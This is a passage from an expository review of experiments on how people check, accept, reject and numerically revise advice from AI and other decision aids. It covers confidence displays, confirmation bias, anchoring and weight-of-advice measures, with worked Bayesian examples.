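Users who spot an error may also have to correct it, which takes further effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied this effort in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Participants reviewed greenhouse gas figures that they were told an AI had extracted from tables in company reports, though the researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Beside each table, participants read a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" and marked it correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to enter the right value whenever they chose "incorrect".

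Having to enter a value discouraged participants from rejecting the AI's figures, so they let more of its errors through but also rejected fewer figures that were right. Some may have looked for the right value and found that the AI had already given it. Overall, participants who had to enter a value made the right call slightly more often than the others (68% of the time compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

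The researchers counted only the final answers, so participants who let an error through may have missed it, or may have noticed it and not bothered to report it. The experiment therefore shows that people reject less advice when rejecting it takes more work, but not that they check less. Participants also chose only between right and wrong, whereas repairing a draft, where the user can keep most of the output, involves other kinds of effort.

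Two other results fit less well with the idea that people check advice when the expected benefit outweighs the effort. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, which should have given them more reason to avoid errors, but it had no clear effect. The bonus was small, though, and most people could not expect to win it. The first three AI figures were all right for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no clear difference to how they treated the next seven. Three errors in a row are a good reason to check more carefully, but only for participants who noticed them.

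How often participants caught an error also depended on the kind of error. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could see only if they understood the reporting rules. On average, they spent almost the same time on a table whether the AI's figure was wrong (54 seconds) or right (55 seconds).

### Showing the aid's confidence

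In several experiments, showing people how confident an aid was did not improve their final decisions. The students in Bartlett and McCarley's dot-colour task, for instance, did not benefit from seeing how strong the aid's evidence was. These results are unexpected if people decide whether to check by weighing the time and effort against the risk of error, because seeing the aid's confidence should then help them accept confident advice quickly and spend their time on the doubtful cases.

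*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) compared confidence information with transparency, meaning a display of how the aid reached its advice. In the experiment, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An aid that was right 75% of the time recommended one of them. On half of the missions, the display also showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account, so a student could see, for example, that it had overlooked rain.

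About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They knew that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85% | 72% | 11.9 seconds |
| Basic, with confidence | 87% | 72% | 11.4 seconds |
| Transparent | 91% | 73% | 10.7 seconds |
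| Transparent, with confidence | 91% | 73% | 10.7 seconds |

The transparent display helped students accept right advice and made them faster, but did not help them reject wrong advice. Confidence information had no overall effect on either kind of decision and did not make the transparent display more useful.

The students did pay attention to the labels. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer over correct decisions (12.0 seconds compared with 10.3) and rejected more of its wrong advice (74% compared with 64%), but they accepted less of its right advice (87% compared with 91%). Tatasciore and colleagues explain the lack of an overall effect by noting that half the missions were high-confidence and half were low-confidence, so students' greater reliance on the aid in the first kind roughly cancelled out their lower reliance in the second. The labels changed how willing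 students were to agree with the aid but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

The experiment also left little room for improvement. The acceptance and rejection rates imply that students with confidence information chose the right vehicle on about 82% of the low-confidence missions and 88% of the high-confidence ones. Accepting all the high-confidence advice would have raised the 88% only to 90%. On the low-confidence missions, they did about as well as students had done in practice without any aid, so the label could improve their choices there only if it led them to check the advice better than they normally did.

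Confidence information is more useful when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft. That aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, and pilots who saw its confidence followed wrong advice less often. Some of them did the opposite of any low-confidence advice. On a two-way choice, this works without any checking if the advice is right 25% of the time, but it is worse than following the advice if the advice is right 60% of the time.

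Other ways of presenting advice have had similarly limited effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers varied how finely the display broke down the advice and whether it included an explanation in words. These changes affected how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Across all the displays, they rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, although the quality of its explanation made a considerable difference.

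Confidence scores can discourage checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that, in ten experiments with a fact-checking assistant, people relied on it too much when it showed its verdicts and confidence scores, but not when it showed only search results and evidence. A score next to a verdict gives people a reason to stop looking, and they may take the score at face value even when the aid is overconfident. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment on how people learn to correct for overconfidence, in which participants repeatedly predicted from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. To learn this outside the laboratory, users would have to find out which answers were wrong, which would often mean checking them.

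## How users look for evidence against the advice

Checking advice helps only if the check could show that the advice is wrong. Suppose a car won't start and a repair app diagnoses a flat battery. The app is right 80% of the time in such cases, and the only other possibility is a faulty starter motor. If the driver turns the key again, the car will fail to start whichever part is at fault, so the chance that the app is right stays at 80%.

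The driver could also switch on the headlights. Suppose they are dim 95% of the time when the battery is flat and 10% of the time when the starter motor is faulty. By Bayes' rule:

- Dim headlights raise the chance that the app is right to 97% (0.76 out of 0.76 + 0.02).
- Bright headlights lower it to 18% (0.04 out of 0.04 + 0.18).

Consider a driver whose car makes no sound when the key is turned, and who is advised that the battery is flat. Bright headlights would be disconfirming evidence, meaning information that counts against the advice. The driver already knows that turning the key again will produce no sound, so doing it provides no evidence for or against the diagnosis. But a driver who tries it and hears nothing may still become more convinced that the battery is flat.

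### Positive and negative tests

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes a well-known experiment on how people choose their tests. Wason asked 29 psychology students to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, and told them that 2, 4, 6 fitted it. The students wrote down further sets, with their reasons for choosing them, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He told them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. Many guessed something like "increasing by two", but the rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

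Only six students gave the right rule at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, compared with 3.7 for the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong. Their ratio of sets that conflicted with their written reasons to sets that agreed with them averaged 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others. Even after hearing that their rule was wrong, students more often than not tried another set that fitted it.

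Psychologists often describe this behaviour as confirmation bias, a tendency to seek or favour information that supports what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, described it differently. In their terms, the students relied on positive tests, which are cases that should fit the rule if the guess is right. A negative test is a case that should not fit. For someone who guesses "increasing by two", the actual rule determines which kind of test can expose the mistake:

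| Actual rule | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Cannot expose it, since every set that increases by two fits | 2, 4, 7 fits, so the guess is wrong |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 does not fit, so the guess is wrong | 4, 6, 2 fits, so the guess is wrong |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 does not fit, so the guess is wrong | Cannot expose it, since no set that breaks the guess fits |

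Wason deliberately chose a rule that positive tests could not distinguish from the obvious guesses. Klayman and Ha argue that in many other situations, positive testing is a good way to find out whether a belief is wrong.

The same distinction applies to decision aids. A radiologist who examines every region that the software has marked is making positive tests, which can reveal false marks but not missed cancers. The radiologist has to search the unmarked regions to find those. An editor who checks every sentence in a draft can find the false ones but may not notice important omissions.

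Having a specific alternative in mind can also help. Klayman and Ha describe a version of the number task by Tweney and colleagues in which the experimenter labelled each set DAX or MED instead of saying whether it fitted a rule. People succeeded much more often, even though they made fewer negative tests than usual, because they treated each label as having its own rule and looked for examples of both. Similarly, a driver who asks what signs a faulty starter motor would produce may be more likely to think of checking the headlights.

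### Users who opened the contrary readings

Skitka's flight task recorded whether students followed a wrong directive, but not whether they had looked at the gauges first. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) solved this problem by hiding the evidence until participants asked for it. Participants supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which could develop nine faults, such as a blocked or leaking valve. When an alarm came on, they had to identify the fault and send the right repair order.

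The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs were hidden until the participant clicked on them, and then they appeared for ten seconds. The computer logged every click. The researchers had also worked out which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. Most faults required two to four readings, and the hardest required two readings and two adjustments to the system.

In Experiment 1, 56 engineering students learned to diagnose the faults by hand and passed a test on the procedures. Fourteen of them then worked without an aid throughout. The other 42 used one of three versions of an aid that diagnosed each fault. One version gave only the diagnosis, another added a list of recommended actions, and the third also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and explicitly warned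 them to check each diagnosis before sending a repair order. While diagnosing faults, all the students also had to record a carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours, then got the next one wrong. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students identified this fault correctly, but 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. The share who followed it was 43% with the diagnosis alone, 50% with the recommended actions and 36% with the version that carried them out. These differences could easily be due to chance.

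Most of these students had kept checking. While the aid was right, they opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed, a share that held steady. They saved effort mainly by opening fewer readings that were useful but not essential. They also checked somewhat less when checking was harder, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. Students whose aid carried out the repairs were the most likely to skip the adjustments that the hardest faults required.

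Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in, as a driver can glance both ways and still pull out in front of a cyclist. The times alone did not settle the matter, because a student could also have noticed a strange value and quickly dismissed it. In Experiment 2, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as the student had responded to a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had checked and what they showed. Eleven of 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis:

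| What the student had done | Number of students |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported the contradiction and still followed the aid | 1 |

Of the four students who could not correctly report the readings, three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal. A normal flow would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. By contrast, only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall everything they had checked. Some students may have noticed the low flow, dismissed it and then misremembered it, but this seems less likely because the questions came so soon after the decision.

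These results partly support Skitka's conclusion that people make commission errors because they fail to check, rather than because they discount what they find. Only one student clearly discounted the evidence. But "failing to check" has to include people who follow the steps of checking without really checking, and who would look careful in a log of their clicks.

Experiment 2 also tested whether students were more careful after seeing the aid fail. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The final wrong diagnosis came after either five or 20 correct ones.

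| Earlier failure? | Followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had not seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no clear difference. In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap lasted throughout. The students who had seen a failure regained trust in the aid as it gave more correct diagnoses, but they kept checking.

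All of these students had heard that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail had an effect that the warning did not. The numbers are small, and the sessions lasted hours rather than months, so it is unclear how long the effect would last in a real job. The experiments do show that access to contrary evidence is not enough. Users also need to notice when a reading differs from what they would see if the advice were right.

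### Pilots who could change the suggested route

An aid that proposes a plan gives users more to do than accept or reject it, and working on the plan might draw their attention to the evidence. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested an aid of this kind with 30 airline pilots, who had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. In each of four simulated flights, the pilots had to decide what to do about bad weather ahead. They could compare up to four routes on a map of current and forecast weather, and the computer worked out the fuel use and arrival time for each. Ten pilots used each of three designs:

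- **Sketching:** pilots drew every route themselves by clicking on navigation points.
- **On request:** pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** pilots had both of these tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start.

Pilots who received a suggestion could accept it, replace it or use it as the starting point for a route of their own.

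The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, tested how pilots would handle a poor suggestion. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms, even though summer storms in Texas often grow or move unexpectedly. A western route was better, despite some forecast turbulence.

| Design | Took the eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
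|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Pilots with the automatic suggestion explored the most alternatives, yet they also took the poor route most often. Several of them looked for evidence against their own alternative but did not appear to look for evidence against the advice. They looked at the suggested eastern route, worked out a western one, and rejected it when they saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third. They then went back to the suggestion, apparently without asking what would happen on the eastern route if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

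The pilots generated and compared alternatives rather than passively accepting the suggestion, so Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation of what went wrong. The difference in exploration was statistically significant, but with only ten pilots per design, the difference between one and four poor choices could easily be due to chance. People can also reach a bad plan without any suggestion, as did the one sketching pilot who took the eastern route. He chose it one leg at a time, turning away from the nearest storm, and never compared the whole route with a western one.

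The first case suggests why drawing a route might help. Every pilot chose to fly north of a storm. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took its path, which passed fairly close to the storm. Two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes took that path, and six stayed further away. To draw their routes, the sketching pilots had to zoom in on a point where one possible leg ran close to the storm, and their comments as they worked show they wondered whether the storm might move. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on a national map, where it seemed fine. None of them worked out a southern route in detail, whereas four of the sketching pilots did. The computer's route was reasonable, so this did no harm.

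Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second case, four sketching pilots flew south of a storm into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking about eight minutes longer than on the northern route. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the winds. Nineteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer went north. In the third case, one sketching pilot flew all the way around the storms to the east, using 24% more fuel than on the western route. In the fourth case, which had fewer possible routes and good arguments for more than one, the designs made no clear difference.

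The experiment is an early test of advice that users can revise, and it suggests that being free to change a plan is not enough to make people find its faults. It does not show whether that freedom helps, because no group had to accept or reject the suggested route as a whole. The only comparison was with how pilots behaved without an automatic suggestion.

Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose between them. They warn that pilots might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one.

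### Showing evidence without a recommendation

An aid can also help people examine the evidence without recommending an answer. Benk and Miller (2026) call this a hypothesis-driven design, and in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* they compared it with designs that gave a recommendation. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a particular theme was present. The AI's answers were right 70% of the time. Each participant completed ten trials with feedback and then ten without.

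The researchers wanted to know how much evidence people required before reporting a theme, which accuracy alone can hide. Suppose that the theme is present in half of the sets. A cautious person reports it in 50% of the sets that contain it and 16% of those that do not. A less cautious person reports it in 84% and 50%. Both are right 67% of the time, but the cautious person misses more themes, while the other reports more that are not there. Benk and Miller measured this difference with a standard formula from signal detection theory:

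*c* = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of sets with the theme in which the person reports it, and *F* is the share of sets without the theme in which the person reports it. *Z* converts each share to a position on a normal curve, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The cautious person's *c* is therefore 0.5 and the other person's is −0.5. A lower *c* means that a person requires less evidence to report the theme.

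| Design | Difference in *c* from having no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with a tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

All three designs with a recommendation lowered the threshold, even the one that let people explore alternatives. The designs did not differ clearly in overall accuracy. Participants averaged 48.5 seconds per decision with the hypothesis-driven design and 28.9 with the plain recommendation. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their thresholds were no different. These participants were not professionals, so this is little evidence of whether expertise protects people at work.

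The shifts for the plain recommendation and the hypothesis-driven design differ by only 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.06, so the contrast between the two approaches is less sharp than it first appears. The baseline value of *c* was 1.16, which is very cautious, so lowering the threshold and reporting more themes may have been sensible. The measure also tracks how readily people reported a theme, not how readily they agreed with the AI. The experiment is good evidence that a recommendation can change the errors people make without changing their accuracy, but weaker evidence that it stops them from looking for contrary evidence.

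### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

People may do a lot of research and still not test the advice. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 106 British freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, before giving a final estimate. They knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

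Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. This was also true of a group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong, so the research was of some use, but their final accuracy was about 74%, almost the same as the AI's.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. One of their example questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed by only one word, which was *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other. The AI's explanation translated the opening phrase and then argued that *klaku* was the word for crying. A participant could look up the opening phrase and find that the AI had translated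 it correctly, but both options contained that phrase, so this didn't help them choose between the two. Only looking up *klaku* or *krixa* could show whether the AI had chosen the wrong option.

Looking only for evidence that confirms the advice is especially risky when the advice is partly accurate. A long explanation can contain many true statements that have little to do with whether its conclusion is right, and a user who checks those first will keep finding support.

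Confirmation bias may not have caused the rise in confidence, however. On questions the AI got wrong, a non-expert's own research may also tend to point to the wrong answer. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to know how people research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer, but only ten people did this. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have helped people who were weak at research and held back those who were strong, but ten people are too few to be sure.

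Telling people what to look for did not help. Half of the 106 participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others. One likely reason is that many of the questions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. For instance, the list for the Lojban example included a question about the opening phrase, which was the same in both options.

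Showing people arguments for both answers was more promising. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each discussed four difficult questions with GPT-3.5, whose initial answer was right on three of them. Half first read an AI-written argument for each possible answer. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% for the others), but they were more accurate on the questions where the AI's initial answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result fits those of the DAX and MED task, in which people did better when they had a second possibility to test.

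Some participants also found errors by questioning the AI. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which the AI's first answer was wrong but the participant ended up with the right one. In 40 of them, the participant got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the AI supported the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions is a way to search for evidence against the advice, but it will fail when an AI is consistently wrong.

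### When the advice agrees with the user

Users often have an answer in mind before they see the advice, and if the advice agrees, they may see no need to check further. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues studied this in *What's the Difference?* (2026), using a simulated AI symptom checker. Their 81 participants read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation, which the researchers had written to agree with or contradict that choice, and made a final choice.

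| | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time for the final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The small average change in confidence after a contradiction combines two opposite effects. People who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident in it. People who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. A human-like voice and a machine-like voice produced similar results.

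Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the difference between +0.96 and −0.09 as a sign of confirmation bias, because they would expect an unbiased person to lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they gain after agreement. But this does not follow when people can switch to the AI's answer. Suppose a person gives their own diagnosis a 60% chance of being right and each of the other two 20%. They expect the AI to be right 80% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the two wrong options. By Bayes' rule:

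- If the AI agrees, the person's diagnosis rises from 60% to 92%.
- If the AI recommends one of the others, that diagnosis rises to 67% and the person's own falls to 25%. The person should switch, and will then be slightly more confident than before.

A person who expects the AI to be right only half the time should go from 60% to 75% confidence in their own diagnosis if the AI agrees. If the AI disagrees, they should keep their diagnosis but lower its probability to 50%. Both people gain more confidence from agreement than they lose from disagreement, although neither is biased. The experiment therefore shows that agreement makes people more confident, but not that they give it too much weight.

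The study also cannot show whether the changes made people more accurate, because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as right or wrong. If the user and the aid have made the same mistake, their agreement gives the user a reason to stop looking when another check would be most useful.

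## How users revise a numerical estimate

When an aid's number differs from the user's, the user can move any part of the way towards it. Researchers usually measure this with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. An aid's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist revises the first estimate to 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the pathologist kept the first estimate and 1 if they adopted the aid's.

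If the true share is 22%, the pathologist's error has grown from 2 percentage points to 8. If the laboratory only needs to know whether the share is above 25%, the revision has also turned a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers call this an accepted negative consultation, in which a person's correct first judgement becomes wrong after wrong advice. But if the true share is 35%, the same revision cuts the error from 15 points to 5. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases because it measures only how far the person moved.

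### Problems with the measure

When the first estimate is close to the advice, even a small revision can produce an extreme weight of advice. Someone who goes from 38 to 43 after advice of 40 has a weight of 2.5, and if the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. People also sometimes move away from the advice, which makes the weight negative. Going from 20 to 10 after advice of 40 gives a weight of −0.5.

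Many researchers therefore drop the cases with small gaps and replace values outside the range from 0 to 1 with the nearest limit. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn that this can hide how strongly people reacted. They instead divided the size of a person's revision by the sum of that revision and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. If the first estimate is 20 and the advice is 40, final estimates of 25 and 10 both score 0.25.

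Another method is to fit one weight to all the answers at once. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the fitted weight on one AI's recommendations was 0.55. The researchers also calculated the weight of advice for the same AI, dropping gaps below five units and limiting the values to between 0 and 1, and got 0.41.

Some of that difference may come from the trimming, but the two methods also count answers differently. The fitted weight minimises the sum of squared errors, so it is an average in which each answer counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the first estimate and the advice. Suppose a person moves 2 units towards advice that is 10 units away on one question, and 28 units towards advice that is 40 units away on another. The individual weights are 0.2 and 0.7, and their plain average is 0.45, but the fitted weight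 is 0.67. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares a fitted weight from one experiment with an average from another may mistake a difference in calculation for a difference in behaviour.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a number or answer they have already seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, showing that even an irrelevant number can affect estimates this way.

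A decision aid's number is usually relevant, so moving towards it is often sensible. For the user and aid with independent errors described earlier, the best weight on the aid was 0.69. A positive weight of advice is therefore not evidence of bias. Anchoring does harm when people move further towards the number than its accuracy justifies.

The risk is probably greater when people see the aid's number before forming their own, because they may then start from it and adjust. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, notes that people often adjust only cautiously from a starting number, however poor a guide it is. (The same review mentions an experiment in which people strayed too far from a good statistical forecast, so this is a tendency and not a law.)

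Suppose an app values a house at £400,000. A buyer finds damp and an old roof, which the app's valuation didn't account for, and takes off £30,000. A surveyor would have taken off £80,000. The buyer looked for evidence against the app's number, found it and revised in the right direction, but still ended up £50,000 too high. An answer can therefore stay much too close to the aid's even when the user hasn't passively accepted it. Experimenters can't use the weight of advice to measure this error, because the buyer never made a first estimate. They would have to compare the buyer's answer with those of people who inspected the same house without seeing the app's number.

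### Pathologists and an AI that counted tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues studied how professionals revise their estimates when using a working AI. The 28 participants (25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff) estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Fifteen of them had more than 15 years of experience. Pathologists make such estimates routinely because many genetic tests are reliable only if the sample contains enough tumour cells. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long, so they usually judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

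The participants first judged all 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged them again with the AI's percentage and a display of the cells it had detected. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers had trained the AI on images from one of the three collections they used, and it made realistic mistakes on the others. Its estimates were highly accurate for about half of the images and substantially too high or too low for the rest.

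| | Average error alone | Average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| 10-second limit | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

Averaged over both conditions, the error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0, a statistically clear improvement. The time limit made people less accurate when they worked alone, but when they worked with the AI its effect was small and could be due to chance.

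The researchers fitted a model that predicted each participant's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's number. The coefficients were 0.55 for the first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's number, so participants gave the two nearly equal weight. This was reasonable on average, since two sources of similar accuracy deserve similar weight if their errors are independent. The AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234.

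The results look worse when judged by the researchers' cut-off of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, participants moved their estimate across the cut-off to the same side as the AI's. They were right to do so 29 times and wrong 38 times. The average error could still fall because many improvements happened far from the cut-off.

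The 38 accepted negative consultations make up about 7% of all estimates made with the AI. The rate must be higher among the images that the AI put on the wrong side of the line, since the AI could cause this kind of error only on those images.

With the countdown, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the first estimate's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Each condition had 19 accepted negative consultations, with an average error of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers interpret this as a sign that time pressure makes the bias more severe. But the errors varied so much that, with so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

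In an appendix, Rosbach and colleagues report the AI's coefficient separately for good and bad advice. It was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Inaccurate advice therefore still seemed to influence people's estimates, though less than accurate advice did. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that participants could not fully disregard poor suggestions, even when they probably recognized them as less reliable.

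### How much of the pull came from the AI

These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because everyone worked alone first and no group repeated the task without the AI. People who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers. If both answers are estimates of the true value and the AI's number is close to that value, the AI's number will help predict the second answer even for someone who never saw it.

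A made-up case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25, and the errors of both the AI and the participants have a standard deviation of 15. Half of the variance in a participant's errors repeats when they see the same image again, and the rest is new. The AI's errors are independent of the participants'. If everyone ignored the AI, its coefficient in the researchers' model would still be about 0.21. It would be about 0.42 if, in addition, none of the participants' error repeated, which is close to the 0.44 the researchers found.

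The same problem affects the comparison of good and bad advice. When the AI was closer to the truth, the first estimate was unusually far off, so a second estimate would tend to be closer to the AI's number even without the advice. The problem also affects the comparison by time limit, because hurried first estimates contain more random error. Some of the 67 changes across the cut-off, both good and bad, would have happened without the AI.

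The AI very likely had some influence, because people move towards an AI's number in experiments with a proper comparison group. This experiment can't establish how strong that influence was, or whether the participants could tell good advice from bad. A third round without the AI, or a second group that never saw it, would have helped answer both questions.

People also relied less on the AI when they had more experience or were more confident in their first estimate. On the researchers' measure from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience and by 0.03 with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an experiment in which people judged from photographs how likely someone was to be over 21. Participants who were 20 points more confident in their own judgement, on a scale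 from 0 to 100, gave the AI about 0.06 less weight. Those who thought the AI 20 percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.07 more. Both patterns make sense, but they improve the final estimate only if people's confidence is well placed, and the fact-checking experiment showed that it often isn't.

### Forecasts that people may change

Whether people can revise an aid's output affects whether they use it at all. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to predict students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Some had to choose between relying entirely on a statistical model's forecasts and relying entirely on their own. Others could choose the model and still change its forecasts within limits. Some of these participants could change every forecast by a small amount, and others could change ten of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked. In a second experiment, participants ranked US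 states by their number of airline passengers.

| Task | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose it when they could change every forecast slightly | Chose it when they could change ten forecasts freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths ranks, in a laboratory | 32% | 76% | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% | 77% |
| Maths ranks, online | 47% | 68–71% | – |

The size of the permitted change hardly affected how many people chose the model. In the third experiment, 71% chose it when they could change each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 71% when the limit was five, and 68% when it was two. Their average changes were smaller than the limits allowed, at 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles respectively.

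People who could make small changes to the model's forecasts generally made more accurate forecasts than people who could make none, because more of them used the model, which was much more accurate than they were. In the airline task, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount chose the model just as often as those who could make small changes, but they made larger changes and did no better overall than people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all.

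The revisions themselves did little good. In a fourth experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to a method for their first ten forecasts, so no one could choose whether to use the model. People who could change the model's forecasts without limit had significantly larger errors than people who had to accept them. Afterwards, everyone chose a method for ten more forecasts:

| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
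|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to ten percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, without changes | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

This table is weaker evidence than the comparison in the first round, because more careful people may have chosen different methods from less careful ones, but the results are consistent. Small revisions made no clear difference to accuracy, and unlimited ones made it worse. We would expect this when users add no information. The participants saw the same nine facts about each student as the model, which had already been trained on data from thousands of students to use them.

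Anchoring probably helped these participants, since staying too close to an aid's number is a problem only if the user could have found a better one. In the first experiment, people who saw the model's forecasts and could use them freely ended up an average of 8.2 percentiles away from them, compared with 18.7 for people who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. Nobody with free use of the model had an average error above 28 percentiles, while some people who worked without it did much worse.

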